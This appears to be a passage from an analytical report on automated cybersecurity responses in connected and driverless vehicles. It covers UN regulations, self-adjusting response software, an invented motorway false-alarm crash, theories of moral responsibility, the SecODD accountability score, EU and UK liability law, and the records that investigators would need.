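The regulation doesn't prescribe particular responses. The vehicle must detect and prevent attacks and support the manufacturer's monitoring, but the manufacturer's staff can handle the response. A car that raises alarms and leaves the response to the operations centre could probably comply, provided the staff deal with threats within a reasonable time.

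After approval, the manufacturer must report at least once a year what its monitoring has found and confirm that its protective measures still work. It must also notify the authority of any change to the vehicle type that affects its cybersecurity performance or the required documents. The authority then decides whether the existing approval still covers the vehicle or the vehicle needs a further assessment.

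### When the response rule changes itself

Software updates fall under a separate regulation, UNECE's *UN Regulation No 156* (2021), which has been in force since January 2021 and requires manufacturers to have a management system for updates. According to the Italian engineering company Intecs Solutions (2021), the regulation mainly requires processes to ensure that updates run safely and don't affect the vehicle's safety or certification, and to inform users. For each update, the manufacturer must also assess whether the existing type approval still applies, according to the software vendor itemis. An identification number represents the software relevant to an approval, and the manufacturer must always be able to show which software versions that number covers.

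These requirements may not cover a response rule that adjusts itself. Regulation 156 defines an update as "a package used to upgrade software to a new version", including a change to the software's configuration parameters. When REACT lowers a rating after a failure, it changes a parameter, but nobody delivers a package and the software has no new version, so the definition, read literally, doesn't cover the change.

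This reading is awkward because two cars could have the same identification number but respond differently to the same attack. An authority might reasonably object that the number no longer matches what it approved. But treating every adjustment as an update would require the manufacturer to assess a change in the middle of an attack, which is impossible.

The most sensible solution is for the authority to approve both the adjustment rule and the limits on the settings it can choose. Adjustments within those limits would then be part of the approved design, while a new rule or limit would count as a change to it. Neither regulation spells this out, so a manufacturer would have to agree it with the authority. The manufacturer would also need to show that every setting within the limits is acceptable, which depends on the proofs and monitors already described.

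Changes that arrive from outside the car are easier to classify. REACT can receive new responses through an external connection, and sending one to approved cars would almost certainly count as an update. The same is true of Medam's design, in which a cloud service improves the detection software and sends signed packages to the fleet. The car returns to the previous version if the new one behaves oddly on its test data. Medam expects new versions every few minutes or hours. Hourly updates would require 8,760 assessments a year, so the manufacturer would have to automate most of the assessment or send updates far less often.

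A manufacturer could avoid the uncertainty by having cars record suggested adjustments without applying them. Engineers would combine the suggestions, test the result and send it to every car as an ordinary update. The cars would adapt more slowly, but they would all have the same settings.

### The regulation on automated driving

Another UN regulation will affect cyber responses that involve driving. In June, a UN forum approved the first global rules for fully autonomous driving, according to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026). Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026) dates the vote to 24 June. The United Nations (2026) notified the countries concerned on 30 July that the rules, draft Regulation 185, will take effect unless more than one-fifth of those countries object within six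 months, so they can't enter into force before the end of January 2027.

Japan's representative explained that the draft depends more on safety management, the safety case and monitoring in use than on strict pass-or-fail tests, according to a meeting record, GlobalAutoRegs' *Information on the amendments introduced in the draft a new United Nations* (2026). A parallel set of global rules requires manufacturers to test in simulation, on tracks and on real roads, according to GlobalAutoRegs' summary, *ADS* (2026).

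This approach lets manufacturers argue that a response the system chooses itself is safe because the system has limits and a monitor, even if nobody can test every choice. It also relies more on the reviewer's judgement. A stop after a cyber alarm is a driving manoeuvre, so the manufacturer of a driverless car would presumably have to include it in the safety case. It is less clear that the safety case would have to cover a response that only blocks a server.

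In September 2026, experts were still revising the guidance on how to apply the rules, according to GlobalAutoRegs. Its *ADS guidance and interpretation document* describes a proposal that would require manufacturers to report any identified threat to a safety-relevant ECU, instead of only the compromise of one. Manufacturers would then also report attacks that a response stopped in time, which regulators need to know about to judge whether responses work. But if "identified" included every unconfirmed alarm, the invented fleet would have to file 100 reports a day about false alarms.

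### Is there a limit on unapproved action?

Medam claims that no automotive cybersecurity standard covers action without human authorisation. This is true of Regulation 155, which requires a response but doesn't specify which actions need a person's approval and which can go ahead without it. Regulation 156, which covers software changes, doesn't settle the question either.

The industry standard ISO/SAE 21434 gives little help, judging by the gaps Grimm found when comparing it with guidelines for ordinary computer networks. The standard has no preparation phase and doesn't distinguish between containing an attack, removing it and restoring normal operation. It also doesn't call for staff to check whether a response worked and try again if it didn't. Its response plan is a document for a single incident, whereas the US guideline NIST SP 800-61 treats the plan as a standing strategy with measures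 of success. The standard also doesn't specify when operating experience should lead a manufacturer to revise most of its risk assessment.

The lack of a preparation phase matters most for responses stored in the car, because engineers have to build and test them before any incident occurs. Grimm does credit the standard with requirements definite enough for an authority to check, and with a risk assessment that covers physical harm, which the network guidelines neglect.

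Medam cites an earlier paper by Grimm and co-authors as support, but the version of that analysis in the dissertation criticises the standard's workflow, terms and methods, not its failure to specify who may authorise an action. It does support the broader point that the standard offers little guidance on incident response of any kind.

Medam also concludes that using the proposed design in full would probably require new regulatory frameworks. But the lack of a rule doesn't by itself mean that new frameworks are needed. Regulation 155 doesn't forbid responses that no person has approved, so an authority could approve a car that discards forged messages by itself, provided the manufacturer has documented and tested that response.

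Manufacturers lack a common criterion, and two authorities might reach opposite decisions about the same emergency stop. Regulation 155 requires authorities to share their methods and criteria and lets them comment on each other's. If they can't agree, the responsible UN working party must settle on a common interpretation, which every authority must then follow. Limits on unapproved action could therefore develop through individual approvals before anyone writes them into a standard.

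## Who answers for a response that causes harm

A driverless taxi is travelling at 110 km/h on a motorway when its intrusion detection system falsely reports forged steering messages, because a software update has changed the car's normal CAN traffic. The car brakes and stops in its lane about six seconds later. Eight seconds after that, a van hits it, injuring the van's driver and the taxi's passenger.

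In this invented case, an analyst at the VSOC saw the alarm and had five seconds to cancel the stop, but didn't. The car then sent a request for help to a remote assistant, who was still looking at the camera images when the van hit. Several people and companies might have to answer for the crash, in different ways. Someone may have to pay compensation without deserving blame, and a company may owe the injured people an explanation even if it did nothing wrong.

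### When a rule stopped the car

If the stop was a fixed response, responsibility is fairly easy to trace. Engineers at the manufacturer wrote a rule that a single alarm of this kind stops the car, including on motorways. Since such alarms are usually false, this was a poor decision, and the manufacturer is the obvious party to blame.

The detector's supplier is a weaker candidate for responsibility. If it disclosed the false-alarm rate honestly, it delivered what it promised, and the manufacturer chose to make the alarm trigger an emergency stop. The fleet operator decided to run taxis on the motorway but couldn't change the rule linking the alarm to the stop. The analyst could judge the alarm but couldn't see the road, and the assistant heard about the stop only after it was over.

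The van driver may also be at fault. At 110 km/h, the van was about 245 metres away when the taxi stopped. An attentive driver who braked as hard as the taxi did would have needed about 140 metres to stop. But drivers rarely expect a stationary car in a motorway lane and may take several seconds to realise that it isn't moving.

If an attacker had provoked the alarm on purpose, the attacker would deserve most of the blame. The manufacturer would still share some of it, because the plan would have failed without the manufacturer's rule. The injured people might not gain much from blaming the attacker, whom the police may never find.

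### When the software selected the stop

Suppose the taxi has an optimiser like REACT, which can either slow the car and leave at the next exit or stop it at once. Two weeks earlier, the same false alarm occurred in a side street. The car slowed down, but the alarm continued because the detector was at fault. The software counted this as a failure and lowered its rating for slowing down, so on the motorway it selects the stop. An identical taxi without that history would slow down and take the exit.

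The engineers can now reply that they never decided to stop this car here. The supplier's detector contributed to the harm twice, by raising the alarm and by mistraining the software. The analyst is in a worse position than before, because the last alarm of this kind led only to a mild response.

Matthias (2004), in *The responsibility gap*, argued that in such cases there may be nobody whom it would be fair to hold responsible. The argument has five steps:

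1. It is fair to hold people responsible only for what they control, which requires that they know the relevant facts and can choose freely between alternatives.
2. With an ordinary machine, somebody has control. The operator answers for a machine that works as the manufacturer specified, and the manufacturer answers for one that doesn't. If a candle burns down a house, the owner is responsible, but if the candle explodes, its maker is.
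3. A machine that learns during use changes the rules by which it acts, so neither the manufacturer nor the operator can predict or control what it will do.
4. Nobody therefore has enough control over a learned action to be fairly responsible for it.
5. Society won't give up such machines, because simpler programs can't do their work.

One of Matthias's examples is a lift that learns the traffic patterns in an office tower and leaves an executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour. The manufacturer may be able to prove that the lift's learning method eventually minimises waiting times, but couldn't have predicted this wait.

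The third step is weaker for the taxi than for the lift. Matthias distinguishes programs that store knowledge explicitly, so people can inspect and correct it, from neural networks, whose knowledge people can only infer from their behaviour. REACT's ratings are plain numbers, so an engineer could have read the lowered rating and restored it during the two weeks between the alarms. The manufacturer therefore had a means of control that it didn't use. The fifth step is also doubtful, because a manufacturer could use a fixed rule, or an optimiser that carries nothing over from one incident to the next.

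#### The choice to delegate

The most direct reply is that people chose to delegate. The manufacturer had full control over its decisions to put an emergency stop on the list, allow it on motorways and sell a car that adjusts its own ratings.

Matthias considers a version of this reply in a footnote. He concedes that a manufacturer might be responsible for selling learning lifts without a proper warning, but he treats this as separate from responsibility for what a lift does. The two do differ, since the taxi's manufacturer would have been just as careless if the motorway had been empty. But people don't usually separate them so strictly. A driver who speeds past a school is equally careless whether or not a child runs out, yet if the car hits a child, nearly everyone holds the driver responsible for the injury as well as the speeding.

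Responsibility seems to depend on whether the delegator could have foreseen this type of harm. The manufacturer could know that its software might stop a car in fast traffic without predicting the exact stop. There is therefore no responsibility gap for most responses on a precisely described list. The gap remains for harm that no competent engineer could have anticipated. Such harm is more likely when a language model writes new firewall rules, although somebody still decided to let the model write them.

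In practice, it can still be hard to say who is responsible when many people contributed to a response, which the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum called the problem of many hands. One team wrote the update, another chose the ratings, a supplier trained the detector, and a manager approved the release. Each had some control, but perhaps none had enough to look like the person responsible. In a large car company, this is probably a more common obstacle to assigning responsibility than a machine that nobody could control.

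### Blaming the nearest person

When it is unclear who is responsible for harm, the person most directly involved may get the blame. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) compares this person to the part of a car that crumples in a crash to protect the driver. A "moral crumple zone" protects the technology, because the blame falls on a human operator who had little control over it.

In 1979 a reactor at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant partly melted down after operators shut off pumps that were cooling it. The operators had no direct indicator of the cooling water level and relied on a misleading reading. Managers had also ignored recurring trouble with the plant's filters. Within two weeks the *Los Angeles Times* nevertheless blamed the accident mainly on human error in a front-page headline.

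The crash of Air France Flight 447 in 2009, which killed 228 people, is closer to the analyst's situation. Under the certification rules that Elish describes, an autopilot works correctly if it gives the pilot a specified time to take over. If the handover then fails, only the pilot can be blamed. A manufacturer could similarly argue that its taxi worked correctly because it gave the analyst five seconds to cancel, as designed.

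Elish's road example is the Uber test car that killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018. Investigators found that the software had misclassified the pedestrian and that the Volvo's own automatic braking was switched off in self-driving mode. The local police chief had already told a reporter that Uber was probably not at fault and that charges against the safety driver were possible. Prosecutors later decided not to charge the company, and in 2023 the driver pleaded guilty to endangerment. She was looking down before the crash and may well have been careless, but Uber had given her a monitoring job that people are known to do badly.

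The van driver could end up in the same role. Google's test cars had a surprising number of rear-end collisions between 2015 and 2017, and the company's announcements generally blamed human drivers. Elish suggests that the cars may have driven more cautiously than the drivers behind them expected. A taxi that stops on a motorway for no visible reason is an extreme case of this.

Operators are not always blamed when an automated system causes harm. When a radiation machine called the Therac-25 gave patients massive overdoses in the 1980s, the press blamed the computer. The technicians had no sign of the malfunction, and the publicity came after months of inquiry. Koopman and Widen describe a more recent case, in which a recall followed at least 14 crashes between partly automated cars and emergency vehicles. The recall was connected with the manufacturer's failure to make drivers pay attention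 and to restrict the system to its intended conditions. Regulators treated inattention as something the manufacturer should have designed for.

#### How people divide the blame

Elish's evidence is a few well-known accidents and the American news coverage of them. Awad, Levine and colleagues (2018) tested the idea with experiments in *Blaming humans in autonomous vehicle accidents*. Participants read short accounts in which a car killed a pedestrian. In the main cases, one driver controlled the car and a second could intervene. Either driver could be a human or a machine. Participants rated each driver's blame and causal responsibility, and the researchers combined the two ratings into one score out of 100.

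When one driver steered correctly and the other swerved into the pedestrian, participants blamed the one who swerved, whether human or machine. In the first study, the blame ratings were about 86 for a human and 82 for a machine, which was not a significant difference. When both made a mistake, because one drove towards the pedestrian and the other failed to intervene, participants blamed the machine less than the human. In the second study, they gave a fully autonomous car a blame rating of 76 for such a crash. When the car had a human backup who also failed to react, the machine's rating fell to 60, and the human's was about 70.

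The effect disappeared in a third study, where the car had to hit either one pedestrian or five. Reading a story is also different from sitting on a jury, and an analyst in an office may seem less responsible than a person behind the wheel. Still, the results suggest that giving the analyst a cancel button could lead the public to blame the manufacturer less, even if nobody can use it in time.

A cautious analyst would also learn never to press the cancel button. An analyst who cancels the stop during a real attack has alone made a mistake and can expect nearly all of the blame, whereas one who lets a false alarm stop the car is only partly to blame, because the machine also made an error.

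### SecODD's accountability score

Kang and colleagues try to base such judgements on evidence. Their SecODD framework, published in October 2026, starts with the security operational design domain, the written limit on what software may do by itself, and then defines four control states.

| State | What the software may do | Example in an office network |
|---|---|---|
| **Advisory** | Propose a response for a person to approve | A response plan waits for an analyst to sign it off. |
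| **Reversible automated** | Act alone if it can undo the action within a set time | The software isolates one computer for a few minutes. |
| **High-impact automated** | Take drastic actions that people have authorised in advance and must review afterwards | The software freezes an account that a critical service uses. |
| **Halt** | Almost nothing | An operator suspends the software and withdraws most of its permissions. |

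The framework also uses P, the probability that a qualified person can override the software within a set time. A company would estimate P from records of how quickly staff acknowledged alerts, whether the override channel worked and who was on call.

Finally, the company has to meet seven conditions for due care:

- It has a dated version of the written limit and a list of forbidden actions.
- People authorise high-impact actions in advance and can review them within a set time.
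- Independent testers have attacked the system and run it without letting it act.
- The system keeps logs that nobody can alter unnoticed.
- The company installs safety-critical updates by the vendor's deadline.
- Staff can override the software through more than one channel, and they regularly rehearse overriding it and undoing its actions.
- The company reports incidents to a registry after 24 hours, 72 hours and 30 days.

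Kang and colleagues call these conditions a safe harbour, although meeting them gives no legal immunity. They combine the three parts into a score:

L = α × O + β × (1 − P) + γ × V

O is 1 if the action was outside the written limit and 0 otherwise. V is 1 if the company materially breached any of the seven conditions and 0 otherwise. The weights α, β and γ are policy choices. A higher score means the company using the software bears more responsibility.

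With all weights at 1, an action inside the limit with a 0.9 chance of intervention scores 0 + 0.1 + 0 = 0.1. An action outside the limit, with a 0.2 chance of intervention and a breached condition, scores 1 + 0.8 + 1 = 2.8. The score is not a sum of money. Investigators use each part of it to identify a document to check, such as the written limit or the log of acknowledgements. They judge the other parties by comparing each one's role, authority, duties and records.

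#### Two invented incidents

Kang and colleagues designed SecODD for office and cloud networks and have tried it only on two invented incidents. In one, defensive software mistakes an approved data migration for ransomware and isolates the server. The isolation is outside the limit, but staff can intervene, the logs are complete and the server can be restored. If P were 0.9, the score would be 1.1. Investigators would mainly fault the company for not telling the software about the migration, but they would also examine the supplier's overly sensitive detection.

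In the other incident, clocks drift during maintenance and many employees' one-time login codes fail. The software misclassifies this as an attack, revokes everyone's credentials and alerts staff only afterwards. Kang and colleagues count this against the company as an action outside the limit with too little chance of intervention. It also seems to breach the condition about authorising drastic actions in advance, so V should arguably be 1 as well. The same failure would then raise the score twice, through both P and V, and a company and its insurer could easily disagree about whether it should.

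### The same score on a motorway

This framework has more serious problems when applied to vehicles, because nobody can undo a crash. The van could hit the stopped taxi after eight seconds, even though the stop looks reversible because the taxi can drive on a minute later, and a company could rehearse it hundreds of times. For vehicles, the control state should depend on the action's worst plausible result, not on whether software can withdraw the command. The motorway stop would then count as high-impact, while briefly blocking one internet address could still count as reversible.

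The score also penalizes fast responses heavily. If a car has to discard a forged braking message within milliseconds, P is practically zero, so the score is at least 1 even when the response is harmless and works perfectly. That is ten times the score of the well-supervised office action. One solution would be to reduce the weight β for actions that can do little harm. Another would be to count an authority's approval before sale as intervention, but only for responses the authority had examined.

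#### Could the score shift blame to the analyst?

The score could shift blame onto the analyst, although Kang and colleagues intend it to apply to the company. Suppose that staff cancelled the stop in time in 90% of the taxi company's drills. P is then 0.9, which lowers the company's score. When investigators next ask who could have prevented the harm, the obvious answer is the analyst, who had a 90% chance of cancelling the stop and didn't, so better drill results make the analyst look worse.

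Such figures may also be too optimistic, because an analyst who knows that a drill is coming will react faster than one who has dismissed hundreds of false alarms that week. Besides reacting quickly, the analyst has to know whether to cancel, which in this case required a view of the motorway.

SecODD makes this shift easier by putting the supervisor on duty and the company in the same row of its table of responsibilities, where they share the duties of writing the limits, approving drastic actions and rehearsing the override. The two need separate rows because a supervisor may have no say over staffing, screen design or the number of alarms. It would also help to measure P with unannounced drills during normal work, and to blame the analyst for a missed intervention only if the screen showed the information needed for the decision. A five-second window to veto a response is a poor basis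 for blame, even if Mayoral-Vilches would count the analyst as part of the decision.

### Liability under the new EU directive

An injured person can receive compensation before the moral question is settled. Under the European Parliament and Council's *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024), the person has to show that a product was defective and caused the damage, but not that anybody was careless. Software counts as a product, whether it runs in the car or in the cloud.

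| Party in the motorway case | Liable under the directive? |
|---|---|
| **Car manufacturer** | Yes, if the car was defective |
| **Detector supplier** | Yes, if its detector was defective and made the car defective |
| **Fleet operator** | Not merely for running the taxis, but yes if it also developed the car or substantially modified it |
| **Company running the VSOC** | Possibly, if the car needs its service in order to perform one of its functions |
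| **Analyst and remote assistant** | Not as employees, though other national law may apply |
| **Attacker, if there was one** | Not under the directive, but under other law |

If several companies are liable, the injured person can claim the full amount from any of them, and the companies settle the shares among themselves. If the manufacturer is outside the EU, the importer or the manufacturer's authorised representative is liable too. Only individuals can claim, and damage to the defective car itself isn't covered. The van's driver could therefore claim for injuries, but not for damage to a van used only for work.

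A product is defective if it lacks the safety that the public is entitled to expect or that the law requires. The manufacturer couldn't avoid liability by warning about false alarms in the manual, because a warning doesn't make an unsafe product safe. It could argue that protection against attacks unavoidably involves occasional false alarms. That argument might succeed if a false alarm blocked an internet connection, but it is much less convincing if the false alarm stopped the vehicle in fast traffic.

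#### Learned behaviour and attacks

The directive largely removes the advantage a manufacturer might gain from letting the software choose. It requires courts to consider how a product's ability to learn affects its safety. In the recitals, which explain the directive's purpose, the European Parliament and Council state that a manufacturer whose product can develop unexpected behaviour should remain liable for the harm. Matthias mostly discusses moral and legal responsibility together, but liability without fault separates them. The manufacturer may have to pay for harm caused by the learned stop even if it would be unfair to blame anyone for it.

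Normally a manufacturer can avoid liability by showing that a defect probably arose after the sale. It can't use this defence if the defect comes from software under its control, or from a missing safety update. A car remains under its manufacturer's control for as long as the manufacturer can send it updates, which for a connected taxi may be its whole life.

A security flaw can make a product defective. If an attacker exploits the flaw, the attacker's role in the harm doesn't reduce the manufacturer's liability to the injured person. But a successful attack doesn't prove that the car was defective, since the public isn't entitled to expect perfect security. A court can reduce the compensation if the injured person was negligent, for example by not installing an update. This might affect a private owner but is unlikely to affect a taxi passenger.

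Under the recitals, the manufacturer isn't liable for a failure of the mobile network as such, but a product that becomes unsafe when it loses its connection could be defective. The manufacturer could therefore face a claim if an attacker jammed the signal and caused a car to stop on a level crossing.

Two other defences would probably do little for the taxi's manufacturer. One applies when a legal requirement caused the defect, but being allowed to sell a car that stops doesn't mean the law required it to stop. The other applies when nobody could have discovered the defect with the most advanced knowledge available at the time, but engineers have known about false alarms for decades.

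#### What is in force

The directive entered into force on 8 December 2024, and EU countries must adapt their national laws by 9 December 2026, according to EU Monitor's *Directive 2024/2853*. The new rules cover only products that reach the market after that date, so almost every car on the road in early December 2026 stays under the 1985 directive unless it is later changed so substantially that it legally becomes a new product. An update or continued learning can be such a change if it creates new risks that the manufacturer's original risk assessment didn't foresee.

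Not every country will have its law ready by the deadline. By August 2026 only Croatia, Hungary and Lithuania had adopted their laws, and eight other countries had published bills, according to the updated survey *EU Member States Begin Rolling Out New Product Liability Rules* (Freeman, Oberschelp de Meneses and colleagues, 2025). *Neues Produkthaftungsrecht* (Nicolas, 2026) reported that Germany's new law would apply from 9 December. But five days before the deadline, Austria's government had not yet put a bill before parliament, according to *Neue Produkthaftung* (Januschewsky, 2026). National versions also differ. Finland's draft, for instance, omits the defence for undiscoverable defects, while Freeman and colleagues report that nine other countries are keeping it.

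### The UK's rules

Northern Ireland also has to implement the EU directive by 9 December, according to CMS's *Transposition Time Updates*. In Great Britain, the Automated Vehicles Act 2024 instead requires each approved self-driving vehicle to have an "authorised self-driving entity", usually the manufacturer or software developer, that answers to the regulator for how the vehicle drives. A person in the driving seat is generally immune from prosecution for the way the car drives itself. If a vehicle travels without such a person, a licensed operator has to oversee the journey.

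Parliament passed the Act in May 2024, but the government planned to implement it fully only in the second half of 2027. Its main authorisation system is therefore not yet in operation in December 2026. Under that system, the regulator would look first to the authorised entity and the operator after the motorway crash, not the analyst.

An earlier law, the Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018, covers compensation. If an insured automated vehicle causes an accident while driving itself, the insurer pays the injured people and can then recover the money from whoever was responsible. The taxi's passenger wouldn't need to find out which computer had failed, though the van driver might receive less for reacting late. Kang and colleagues cite this Act as a model for their conditions of due care, but the Act makes the insurer pay however careful the company was.

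### The records an investigation needs

All these rules depend on someone being able to find out what happened. For the fixed response, investigators need a record of the alarm, the version of the response rule, the speed and other readings it used, the command that followed, and the time of each. With that record, they can rerun the rule to check whether it produces the same stop.

For the self-selected response, they also need the ratings and weights at that moment, any random numbers, and the scores of the rejected options. Otherwise they might run the same software with its original ratings, see the taxi drive on to the next exit, and conclude that the software could not have chosen to stop. Limited storage doesn't justify omitting these data. REACT has 33 responses with six ratings each, and each rating has four possible values, so all the ratings fit into about 50 bytes.

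To tell a false alarm from an attack, investigators need the CAN messages from before the alarm. Thirty seconds of messages, at 1,000 a second and 20 bytes each, would take up about 600 kilobytes. To judge the analyst fairly, investigators also need to know what the screen showed and when, how many other alarms were waiting, and whether the cancel command could have reached the car in time.

SecODD's logging requirements include most of the vehicle data on this list, along with the software's confidence in its decision and identifiers for each component. Kang and colleagues want the system to store the log where the defensive software can't rewrite it, and for drastic actions they recommend a one-way data connection. Both precautions are sensible, since an attacker would want to erase the evidence. But they suggest a pass mark of 95% of the required records. If an investigation requires 20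 records, the company could pass without the one that contains the ratings.

Existing vehicle recorders weren't designed for this. Event data recorders, which the EU has required in all new cars since July 2024, keep about five seconds of data before a crash, such as speed and braking. The taxi's alarm came 14 seconds before the collision, so the recorder would show only a stationary car. UN Regulation 157, on automated lane keeping, requires a separate record of events such as switching the system on and starting a minimal-risk manoeuvre. That record would show when such a car began to stop, but not which security alarm had made it stop or which alternatives the software had rejected.

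UN Regulation 155 requires vehicles to support the forensic analysis of attacks, but it doesn't specify which data they must keep or for how long. Under the EU directive, a court presumes that a product is defective if the manufacturer withholds relevant evidence, or if the product lacks a logging function that the law requires. Neither presumption clearly applies to a manufacturer that never stored the ratings, because it has no evidence to withhold and no rule clearly required it to store them. The injured passenger could still ask the court to presume a defect because the technology makes proof excessively difficult, but would first have to show that a defect was likely.
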